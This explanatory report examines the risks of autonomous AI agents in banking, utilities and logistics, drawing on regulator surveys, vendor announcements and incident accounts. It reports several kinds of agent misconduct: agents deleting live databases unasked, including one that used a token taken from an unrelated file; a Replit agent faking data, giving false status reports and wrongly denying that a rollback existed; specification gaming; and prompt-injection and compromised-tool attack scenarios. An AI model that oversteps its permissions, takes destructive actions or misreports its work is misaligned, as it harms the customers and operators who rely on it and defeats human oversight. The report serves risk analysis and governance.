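# Institutional risk from autonomous AI systems in essential services, finance and logistics

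## What does an institution risk when an AI system acts without confirmation?

Banks, utilities, transport operators and logistics firms have run automatic systems for decades. More recently, some have begun to use *autonomous AI systems*, which carry out actions such as sending a payment, rerouting a shipment or restarting a server without a person confirming each one. In a survey by two British regulators, 80% of the responding financial firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them broad autonomy, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news outlet 凤凰网财经. Official guidance is even more recent than the practice. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives the expectations of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's conduct regulator for finance, dates from late November 2026.

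### Rules, advice and action

Fixed-rule automation follows rules that a programmer wrote. A standing order pays the rent on the first of the month, and a controller in a pumping station opens a valve at a set pressure. Engineers call the computers and controllers that run physical machinery *operational technology*. A bad rule can do a lot of damage, but someone can read it beforehand and work out what the system will do with a given input.

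An advisory AI system produces a recommendation, such as a fraud score, and a member of staff decides what to do with it. In the legal study *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that responsibility does not shift when a system only advises, because a person at least in theory makes the final decision. They add that the person may in time start approving recommendations without judging them. An AI system that acts makes the decision and carries it out. The difference depends as much on the procedure around the software as on the software itself. The same model can advise in one department and act in another, and a bank can turn an advisory system into one that acts by removing a single approval screen.

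Most of the current interest is in *AI agents*, which are autonomous or partly autonomous systems that use an AI model to plan steps and call on software tools to reach a goal. The user sets the goal and leaves the agent to decide how to reach it, as a manager might with an employee. Reed and colleagues think firms can't treat agents like employees, whose actions they already answer for, because agents are harder to predict. An agent imitates causal reasoning and may mistake a correlation for a cause. Its tolerance for risk may differ from the firm's in ways the firm can't easily see. The explanation it gives for a decision may have nothing to do with how it reached that decision. A manager's sense of what a sensible employee would never do is therefore a poor guide to what an agent might do.

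The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, describes what goes into an agent:

- The **model**, usually a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text), interprets the situation and chooses what to do.
- **Tools** are the other programs it can operate, such as a database, an email account or a payment system.
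- **Memory** holds information from earlier steps or earlier jobs.
- **Permissions** fix what the tools will let it read, change or send.
- **Triggers** are the conditions on which it starts work.

An agent's permissions largely determine its *blast radius*, which is how many accounts, records, machines or customers one harmful action can reach. The model is a separate risk because an outside supplier usually controls it. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that an agent the bank fully tested yesterday may run on a materially different model today, without anyone at the bank having changed anything. Tools and data sources also expose the agent to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them.

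### An invented example: the payment-repair agent

In this invented example, some of a bank's outgoing payments fail every day, for example because a bank code is missing or the payee's name doesn't match the account. Clerks used to look up the correct details and resend the payments. Now each failed payment triggers an AI agent, which reads the error, searches for the correct details, edits the payment and releases the money.

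| Tool | What the agent has permission to do | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed-payment queue | Read each payment and its error | Nothing to undo |
| Customer records, past payments, customer messages | Read | Nothing to undo |
| Outside directory of bank codes | Look up | Nothing to undo |
| Payment editor | Change payee name, account number, bank code and reference | Yes, until release |
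| Release command | Send the money | Often not in time |

The agent cannot change the amount of a payment or open an account. It carries out 10,000 actions a day, each of which corrects and releases one payment. If it finds no convincing match, it passes the payment to a clerk, but nobody looks at the payments it releases.

Narayanan and Nagaraj sort tools by severity, from reading internal data up to making changes that nobody can reverse, and they put wire transfers in the top class. An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo in time to prevent the harm, such as settling a payment or deleting data that has no backup. This agent edits a payment and releases it within moments, so a clerk has almost no time to correct the edit. Rating the tools one at a time would miss this, because the payment editor by itself looks much safer than the release command when a clerk could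 change an account number back.

The agent would also fall outside the six agencies' advice, which is to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

### Five steps of oversight

"Autonomous" covers a range of arrangements. Narayanan and Nagaraj divide it into a scale of five steps:

| Step | Name | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-in-the-loop | Approve every action |
| 2 | Human-on-the-loop | May intervene; the action goes ahead after a timeout |
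| 3 | Supervised autonomy | Review the collected action logs once a day |
| 4 | Asynchronous oversight | Deal with exceptions; routine actions go unreviewed |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Review no individual actions |

Everything from step 2 upwards counts as autonomous under the definition above, but the biggest drop in human control is probably between steps 2 and 3. The timeout at step 2 still gives a person a moment to stop the action, while the daily log at step 3 is read only after the action has happened. This difference matters a lot for a released payment but hardly at all for a draft letter sitting in a folder.

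The payment-repair agent works at step 4, where the weak point is how an exception is defined. The agent passes a clerk only the payments it flags as uncertain, so a wrong but plausible repair never reaches a clerk, and the bank may first learn of it when a customer complains.

The scale is only a useful vocabulary. Narayanan and Nagaraj use it to calculate a numerical risk score and test the scheme on a simulated set of 17 agents, so their work doesn't show how banks supervise real ones. The scale also classifies the written procedure, not how carefully people carry it out. A clerk who approves 500 repairs an hour without reading them counts as step 1, but offers less protection than an attentive colleague monitoring a timeout at step 2.

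### What goes when the confirmation goes

Regulators mention speed first. According to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, attributed the new risk mainly to "the ability for something to be done at pace". If an agent handles 10,000 payments a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, it will handle about 830 during a fault that goes unnoticed for two hours. The six agencies also warn that agents can act faster than humans can monitor them.

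At two minutes per check, confirming 10,000 payment repairs a day takes 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour days on nothing else. This workload makes it tempting to remove the confirmation, but at that volume, even an error rate of one in a thousand means ten misdirected payments a day.

Clerks also make mistakes, possibly more than an AI agent does, but an agent's mistakes can spread further. A clerk who misunderstands one foreign bank's account format gets the payments on one desk wrong, while an agent with the same misunderstanding can mishandle every payment in that format until somebody stops it. The bank also cannot count on the agent to be consistent. Narayanan and Nagaraj note that an agent may take different sequences of actions from identical prompts, so a test covers only the sequences the agent took during that test.

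The last change is the loss of a chance to catch errors before they do harm. The effect depends on the share of errors the check was catching. If an agent makes *n* errors and the person confirming catches a share *c* of them, *n*(1 − *c*) get through. Removing the check lets all *n* through, which multiplies the harmful errors by 1/(1 − *c*). With ten errors a day, removing a careful clerk who catches eight raises the number that get through from two to ten, a fivefold increase, while removing a bored clerk who catches one raises it only from nine to ten. A bank that wants to know how much protection it would lose by removing confirmation has to measure *c* first, for instance by planting known errors among the payments.

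### Three separate things to lose

An institution can lose continuity, meaning that a service stops. It can lose assets, meaning money, goods or data. It can also lose trust, meaning that customers, business partners or supervisors become unwilling to rely on it. These losses often occur together in a bad incident, but they can also occur separately.

The six agencies describe a hypothetical case in which an organisation loses only assets. The organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, and then changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every step. Purchasing continues as normal, so the organisation keeps its continuity, and it keeps the trust of outsiders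 at least until someone discovers the attack.

The invented bank could also suffer a disruption to its service without losing any money. Suppose a supervisor suspects a fault and switches the agent off. Nothing was wrong, but thousands of repairs pile up while clerks return to the *fallback*, the manual or simpler automatic way of running the service. The bank could also lose only its customers' trust. Suppose every repair has been correct and on time, but a newspaper reports that software has been rewriting customers' payment details without supervision. Some of those customers might well leave.

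The distinction matters in practice because protecting one of the three can harm another. Switching the agent off protects the money but interrupts the service. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, accepts this trade-off in *Operational resilience*. Keeping a service going can do more harm than suspending it, for example when the firm can't be sure that the underlying data are right.

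### How institutions describe these losses

*Operational risk* is the risk of loss within one institution from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. This definition closely follows *Operational risk* (2026), guidelines from the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards. The Committee's definition includes legal risk but not reputational risk, so a bank that counts only operational risk will tend to notice misdirected payments but miss the loss of customers. The Committee does ask banks to consider reputation where appropriate.

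British regulators start from the service instead. An *important business service* is one whose interruption would seriously harm customers, the institution or the wider system. This merges two official definitions given in the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021). The PRA's covers the soundness of the firm and the stability of the financial system, while the FCA's also covers intolerable harm to clients. Both concern services to people outside the firm, so payroll doesn't qualify. The payment-repair agent wouldn't qualify either, but it is part of making customers' payments, which does. Similarly, the PRA reasons that if a trade needs clearance from the risk department, the clearance process has to be resilient too.

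For each such service the firm sets an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption it will accept. British rules require a time limit, such as 24 hours or the end of the day, and the firm can add other measures, such as a number of interrupted transactions. The PRA tells firms to assume the disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability. This approach suits AI agents rather well, because a bank can decide how long its customers can wait without knowing how often the agent will fail.

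Two technical targets support the tolerance. NIST's *RTO* (NIST is the US standards institute) defines the recovery time objective as how long a system's components can be in recovery before the organisation's work suffers. NIST's *RPO* defines the recovery point objective as the point in time to which the organisation must recover its data after an outage. Suppose the invented bank's payment database fails at three in the afternoon and the latest backup is from noon. Restoring that backup might meet both targets, but it would not recover the money from the 1,250 or so payments the agent released in those three hours. Worse, the restored queue may list some of those payments as still waiting for repair, and the agent may send them again.

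All of these measures work best when a service has visibly stopped. If an agent pays the wrong accounts all morning, the service keeps running, so measuring downtime would not reveal the error. A firm can cover part of this gap with additional measures, such as a limit on misdirected payments, but only if it thinks to set them.

*Systemic risk* is the risk that many institutions fail together, or that one failure spreads, so that the whole sector stops working properly. The regulators' definitions are specific to finance. The FCA rulebook's entry on *systemic risk* refers to disruption with serious consequences for the financial system and the real economy, and *Systemic Risk*, from the International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI), attributes the disruption to an impairment of all or part of the financial system. A textbook chapter, *Systemic Risk and the Financial System*, discusses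 a "domino" model and a "tsunami" model, which roughly correspond to contagion and common exposure. *Contagion* is the spread of a failure from one system or institution to others through the links between them, as when the bank's misdirected payments leave a business customer unable to pay its own suppliers. *Common exposure* is the dependence of many institutions on the same model, supplier or software. If fifty banks rent the same model for payment repair and an update makes it misread one account format, all fifty can start sending money to the wrong place on the same morning, even though none of them passed the fault to another.

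## How much authority do AI systems have today?

Few British financial firms expect to run anything like the invented payment-repair agent soon, though most already use AI. The main evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey on the subject with the FCA, published on 26 October. Of the firms that responded, 86% used AI. That figure is almost no guide to how much authority AI has, because it counts a firm that uses AI to summarise emails the same as one that lets it send money. Of the firms that answered the detailed questions, no more than 9% had, or expected to have within the coming year, agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

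### What the British firms reported

The survey received responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, according to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026). Only 105 completed the full version, which contained the detailed questions about agents. The firm counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and rounded.

| What the firm has deployed | Share of the 105 | Firms | What people do |
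|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that support decisions | 80% | 84 | Make the decision |
| Agents that act within predefined rules | 46% | 48 | Set the limits |
| Agents with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 | Approve certain actions |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 | Have limited involvement in real time |

The shares add up to 150% because many firms run more than one kind of agent.

At least 46% of these firms seem to run an autonomous AI system, meaning one that can act without confirmation. The total would be 70% if no firm appeared in more than one of the bottom three rows, so the true figure lies between the two. An agent that follows predefined rules acts without confirmation if nobody has to approve each action, and an agent with conditional autonomy does so whenever it takes an action outside the approval list. The 2% favoured in press coverage is too low because it leaves out both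 kinds of agent. The invented payment-repair agent would probably count as conditional autonomy, since it passes doubtful cases to a clerk.

What agents act on matters as much as how freely they act. DIGIT reports that productivity and coding agents were the most common types. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, although planned deployments would raise this to 34%. Firms have therefore given agents authority mostly over office work and software, and far less over money. However, a coding agent with access to live systems could disrupt payments without initiating one, by breaking the software they run on.

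Trading firms appear to be just as cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report summarised by 凤凰网财经. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders said they would keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have a personal stake in that question, but the survey supports the same conclusion.

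### How much weight the figures can bear

Only two of the 105 firms reported AI with broad autonomy, so the survey can't estimate that share precisely. Even if the firms were a random sample of British finance, the true share could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%, and the true value for the 46% figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 56%. The sample was not random, and these ranges don't account for the possibility that firms that finish a long questionnaire about AI use more of it than firms that give up or never start. The regulators present the results as evidence about the participating firms only.

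The firms were also reporting on themselves to their own regulators, which gives them some reason to make an agent sound more tightly controlled than it is. Some may not know how tightly their agents are controlled. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. A firm without monitoring can report what its policy allows an agent to do, but will struggle to check whether the agent keeps to it.

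Another problem is that the sector's percentages count each firm once, regardless of its size or how many actions its agent performs. If a large bank handed an agent much of its payment processing, the percentages would barely change.

Comparisons over time are weak too. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) recorded a rise in the share of firms using AI from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024. The share then rose to 86%. But the regulators warn that changes in the survey's respondents and scope limit direct comparison. The rise is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

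The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, assesses AI use by function instead of by firm. In November 2026 it judged that the use of agentic AI in systemically important functions remained limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). That judgement has no number attached, but it covers some of what a count of firms misses, because a single agent inside a major payment system would matter more to the FPC than fifty agents drafting memos.

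The judgement may also soon be out of date. Earlier in 2026, the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that it expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to deploy more advanced AI. The FPC had already asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have illustrated how hard agents are to control, both individually and in groups. Of the firms that completed the survey, another 14% planned to introduce agents within a year, which would bring the total to 94%.

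### Agents that arrive with the banking software

Banks can get AI agents from their software suppliers instead of building their own. Many banks rent their *core banking software*, the system that records accounts, deposits and transactions, from a few large suppliers. Two of those suppliers announced agents within ten days of each other in May 2026. The details below come from the suppliers' own statements, which are also advertisements.

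FIS is developing a Financial Crimes AI Agent with the AI company Anthropic (FIS, 2026). When a bank opens a money-laundering case, the agent gathers evidence from the bank's systems, compares the activity with known patterns of crime and brings the riskiest cases to an investigator. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were due to be among the first to use it, and a wider release was planned for the second half of 2026. Anthropic's head of financial services said that "every decision stays with the investigator", so the agent is an advisory system by the definition used so far. It would still have considerable influence, because an investigator who follows its ranking may never open the cases it ranks lowest.

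FIS advertises more autonomy than its product has. "Every bank in the world wants AI that acts, not just assists," said its chief executive, Stephanie Ferris. The company plans agents for making credit decisions, keeping deposits, signing up customers and preventing fraud. Banks might be tempted to remove the human decision in some of these areas, for instance because an applicant is waiting for an answer.

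Fiserv (2026) announced agentOS, a platform on which banks can run agents from Fiserv, other companies, or their own staff. Six institutions were helping to develop it, and two of them were already running pilots. At Boulder Dam Credit Union, an agent writes a daily operations report in seconds instead of ten minutes, which is useful but requires little authority. First Interstate Bank's agent seems to have more authority, because it enters new commercial loans directly into the core banking system. Fiserv promises policy controls and human oversight but doesn't specify whether a person confirms each loan record, which determines whether the agent is autonomous. Both institutions advertise time saved, but neither gives an error rate.

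Fiserv expected agentOS to be widely available by August 2026. EIN Presswire's *A Catastrophic Gap Has Been Identified* (2026), a press release promoting a white paper on AI in banking, puts Fiserv's customers at 6,000 financial institutions, of which 3,000 use its core systems. In May the platform had six development partners, or 0.1 per cent of that customer base, so its importance lay in its potential reach. The release also argues that small banks and credit unions lack the bargaining power to demand their own terms for governing the agents. It uses an alarmed tone to sell the white paper, but the argument is plausible because a credit union can't easily replace the software that holds its accounts.

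### Agents that customers bring

Customers can also give an agent authority by sharing their login with it. Several large American institutions have tried to stop this. According to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), the broker Charles Schwab is blocking unauthorised agents that try to log in on behalf of clients. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, objects less to AI than to outside agents using clients' credentials to operate inside Schwab's systems beyond its control. Schwab plans a controlled connection that would let outside models read balances and investment research but not transfer money.

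Other banks have slightly different rules for outside agents. Citigroup doesn't allow third-party agents to log in to customer accounts or transact directly on its digital banking platform. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank won't let just any outside agent into its systems, while Brian Moynihan of Bank of America wants a person involved in authorising money before it leaves. These policies cover only outsiders' agents, so they don't show how much authority the same banks give their own. To enforce them, banks must also be able to tell an agent from a customer when both use the same password, and a survey of what banks have deployed would miss any outside agent that gets through.

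### Why surveys disagree

Published figures for AI in finance vary widely, and differing definitions explain much of the variation. CIO Dive reports a finding by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms, or about 58% of all the firms, gave them autonomy. If "autonomy" includes acting within set limits, the fair comparison is with the British range of 46% to 70% rather than the British 2%, and the two surveys roughly agree.

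"Deployed" is an equally loose term. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the British law firm Burges Salmon, describes a global survey in which over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents but only around 21% were past the pilot stage. The British regulators' 80% could include a firm with one coding assistant in one team. Some surveys don't measure agents at all. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of the firms surveyed had generative AI in production, a category that includes any chatbot that drafts text for staff.

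Survey results also depend on which firms respond. Burges Salmon suspects that the 21% consists mostly of fintechs, young technology-based companies with no old systems to work around. A survey with many fintechs will find more advanced agents than a survey of insurers. Forecasts are hard to check for the same reason. In December 2025, Reuters reported a prediction by the research firm Gartner that 40% of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026. The British survey found twice that share two months before that date, but it covered only 105 volunteers in one country, so it doesn't show that Gartner was wrong.

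Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* reports a finding by the software supplier Finastra that 99% of British financial firms used AI. The regulators' figure is 86%. Different samples could explain the gap, but the regulators' figure deserves more trust because Finastra sells technology to banks and benefits if they believe that all their competitors have already bought some. Neither figure measures how much authority firms give their AI systems.

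### Energy, water, freight and warehousing

All of these surveys cover financial firms, so they don't show how much authority AI has in energy, water, freight or warehousing. The British percentages can't be used as estimates for those sectors. Their most important category, action within predefined rules, would produce misleading answers in a survey of water companies, because it also describes ordinary fixed-rule automation. A company could truthfully report thousands of automatic actions an hour, none of which involved AI.

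It is a mistake to count every use of AI as a transfer of control. In one warehouse, a buyer might read a model's demand forecast before ordering stock, while in another the forecast goes straight into the ordering system. Managers at both would answer yes if asked whether they use AI in stock management.

Counting the companies that use AI would be even less informative here than in finance, because a utility where AI controls one of 500 pumps would count the same as one where it controls all 500. A more useful measure would be the share of pumps, switches, vehicles or inventory orders that an AI system can control without confirmation, along with how often staff overrule it. Operational technology would also have to be counted separately from office software, since an agent that answers a water company's billing emails may have a great deal of autonomy but no connection to the systems that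 supply water.

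## How can one AI system stop a service or destroy data?

The best-documented accidents with AI agents happened at software companies, where the agents were writing or maintaining code. Banks and utilities run on software too, and many British financial firms already use coding agents.

Most of these accidents followed a similar pattern. Someone gave an agent an ambiguous goal, and the agent had, or found, broader permissions than the task required. It drew a wrong inference and acted on it faster than a person could. People noticed too late to prevent the damage, and recovery took hours or days.

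An agent can cause harm while pursuing a goal that sounds harmless. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies, an organisation tells an agent to maximise a system's uptime, and the agent disables security updates to avoid reboots. If a server restarts for five minutes a month to install updates, its uptime is 99.988%. Disabling the updates raises that to 100% but leaves the server open to attack. The agencies call this *specification gaming*, which means achieving the literal goal while defeating its purpose. Tighter permissions might not help much, since an agent that maintains servers probably needs some control over updates. Operators wouldn't see the problem in the uptime figures either, because those would have improved. Agents have done real damage while pursuing more modest goals.

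### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, is the most detailed source. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running on another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the *staging environment*, a copy of the service for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match.

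The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. For this it needed a *token*, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent a single command, and the volume, which held the live data, was gone in nine seconds.

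Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too, and PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

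Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company recovered the whole database and keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says the recovery came two days after the deletion. That article wrongly describes Cursor as an Anthropic product, but its timing fits Crane's account. The deletion still counts as an irreversible action because the bookings came back too late for Saturday's customers.

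Crane says every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. The narrower tokens for scripts seem to limit where a program can act more than what it can do there. If PocketOS needed to manage domains for its live service, a token limited to the live environment might still have let a program delete the live database.

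When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats the list as a confession, but such explanations are unreliable, and the command itself is much better evidence. One of the rules the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's *API*, the interface that lets other programs send Railway commands, but a sensible employee would have understood the rule to cover that too.

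### Replit's shared database

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a service that builds apps from plain-language requests, deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The database covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The user, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had also given the agent standing instructions to change nothing without his permission. Those instructions were only text, so they did not block the agent from running commands.

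The agent ran a routine developer's command. heise's *Artificial intelligence* explains that the command reached live data because Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the finished app. The agent later wrote that it had acted because the database appeared empty, but this too is only its own account. With a separate test database, the same mistake would have deleted only some of Lemkin's test records.

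The agent also made the problem harder to detect and repair. Lemkin said it had earlier produced fake data and a report that falsely described almost every system as working. After the deletion, it wrongly told him that no automatic backup existed and that he couldn't roll the database back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback feature, and Lemkin recovered the data manually.

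Neither Fortune nor heise gives a time for the deletion or the recovery. Lemkin said he lost around 100 hours of work and that the app was a demo, though it contained real data. This makes the accident much smaller than the phrase "company database" suggests. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to a development database instead of the live one.

### A supervised deletion at DataTalks.Club

Staff can watch an agent delete a live system without realising it. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (2026) describes how this happened to him on 26 February 2026. He ran DataTalks.Club's course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work, and was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move another website to Amazon's cloud.

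Grigorev managed both with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases to match a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a record of what it has already built. He had left this file on an old computer, so Terraform found no record of the live system and began building everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent, and told it to delete only the duplicates.

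Grigorev then copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and didn't stop it. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with every backup he could see.

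Barely an hour had passed since Grigorev started work. Amazon's support staff found a backup that he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev blames himself, with some justification. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, and he overruled it to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

### The disputed outage at Amazon

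Amazon's accident is the most relevant to a large institution, but its facts are the least certain. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said AI tools received the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers in this case hadn't needed the usual approval from a second person.

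Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its own figure in place of the 13 hours, and it doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Neither account mentions backups or explains how the engineers restored the service.

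The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. In March, Fortune (2026) described internal Amazon documents whose first version listed changes made with generative AI among the causes of a run of incidents. That point had disappeared by the time staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, and that AI hadn't caused it.

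### Where someone could have stopped each accident

| Accident | Earliest good opportunity | Last opportunity before the damage |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Permission: a token that could manage domains but not delete data | Action: the 48-hour delay that Railway already applied to deletions from its dashboard |
| Replit | Permission: a separate database for testing | Action: a technical block on changes during the freeze |
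| DataTalks.Club | Goal: a separate setup for the new website | Action: a check of what "destroy" would delete |
| Amazon | Permission: a narrower role for the engineer | Action: approval by a second engineer |

The table omits faster detection because it would have helped little in the three database deletions. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but a single command had already done all the damage.

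Detection helps more when damage builds up over time. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an allegation that Claude Code deleted a developer's files at that rate. If the deletions were evenly spread, stopping the agent after ten seconds would have limited the loss to about 4,700 files.

Each outage lasted as long as recovery took. For an institution with a 24-hour impact tolerance, Amazon's outage would have been within the limit, Grigorev's right at it, and Crane's about a day over it.

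### Five classes of risk

The six agencies divide the security risks of agents into five classes. *Privilege* risks come from permissions wider than the job requires, such as PocketOS's domain token. *Design and configuration* risks come from how an organisation sets up the system, such as Replit's shared database. The agencies describe a customer-support agent whose permissions are checked only at start-up. An attacker who takes over its scheduling add-on can keep using the old authorisation, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

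*Behaviour* risks concern what an agent does with its permissions. They include specification gaming, misread instructions and false statements, like the one about Replit's rollback. In the agencies' scenario, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider has no authority over them.

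*Structural* risks, which come from the connections between agents, tools and outside systems, can stop a service without deleting anything. A small coordination fault makes several agents repeatedly revise their plans and hand tasks to each other until the system runs short of capacity. Some agents then produce false outputs, which the others accept as true. The four accidents don't illustrate this well, because each account describes only one agent.

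The last class, *accountability*, covers the difficulty of tracing an action to its cause. This difficulty can prolong an outage, though it wouldn't normally start one. A team that can't tell which agent changed a set of records will struggle to work out which records to restore. Even with a single agent, Grigorev didn't notice the swapped state file until his platform was down.

The five classes are a decent checklist, but they overlap too much to sort accidents into separate groups. The PocketOS accident fits at least the first three. The classes come from security agencies, and most of the scenarios involve attackers or malicious insiders, whereas none of the four accidents did. No class specifically covers backups, though the agencies do recommend rollback and reversibility.

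### Would a careless employee or a script have done the same?

Amazon argues that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) describes an accident in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished season of a competition show, and the backup system failed. The Swedish broadcaster, TV4, responded much as Amazon did, blaming "the human factor" and not AI. If such accidents are ordinary access-control failures, a careless employee or a simple script with the same permissions should have been just as dangerous.

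Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer used the same command to delete the wrong volume and lost a live database, according to a post on Railway's support forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer had meant to remove another volume attached in the same place. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab argues that a human knows the difference between staging and production, but this seems to overstate how reliably people avoid such mistakes.

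Scripts can be just as destructive as AI agents. Grigorev's "destroy" command would have deleted the same things if he had typed it himself or put it in a script with the wrong state file. A far worse AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took many customers' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) presents the company's new 48-hour delay as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent".

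The comparison is weaker for what happened at PocketOS before the command. A script written for the staging job would have hit the mismatched login details and stopped with an error. It wouldn't have searched other files for a password or decided to delete a volume. A careless employee might have done both, but would more likely have used the dashboard, where a deletion took 48 hours to become final. The employee might also have hesitated to use a password from an unrelated file.

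Another Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported a similar case in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*. The customer asked Railway's built-in agent only to analyse a connection error, but it set up a new database and deleted the disk that held the old data. The report is uncorroborated, but it seems to conflict with Abdelwahab's assurance that Railway's agent submits all destructive operations for review.

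Anthropic had already seen its model take this kind of initiative. In its system card for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" but found the overall rate of misbehaviour comparable to the previous model's. NDTV quotes a passage about "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. The American Bazaar describes one instance in which the model used an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub that wasn't its own. The PocketOS agent ran on the same model and did much the same thing.

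*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic system card, suggests that the risk of destructive actions depends heavily on the model as well as its permissions. On a test of such actions in live systems, Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time and the newer Mythos Preview 0.8%. In another test, where the testers wrote the start of the model's response, the gap was smaller: Opus 4.6 acted destructively 40–48% of the time and Mythos Preview 18–25%. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models in artificial situations, so they don't measure the accident rate at a real company.

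The objection is about half right, because poor access control explains why the losses were so large but not why an agent with a minor job in a test environment deleted anything at all. Agents also make old access-control mistakes more dangerous. A forgotten token on a developer's computer may do no harm for years if nobody looks for it, but an agent that searches the computer whenever it meets an obstacle is much more likely to find and use it.

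### Counting accidents

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera, which sells security software for AI agents, calls the cases "alarming". Even if all 188 are real, they don't show how often agents cause damage, because the count leaves out agents that ran without causing any.

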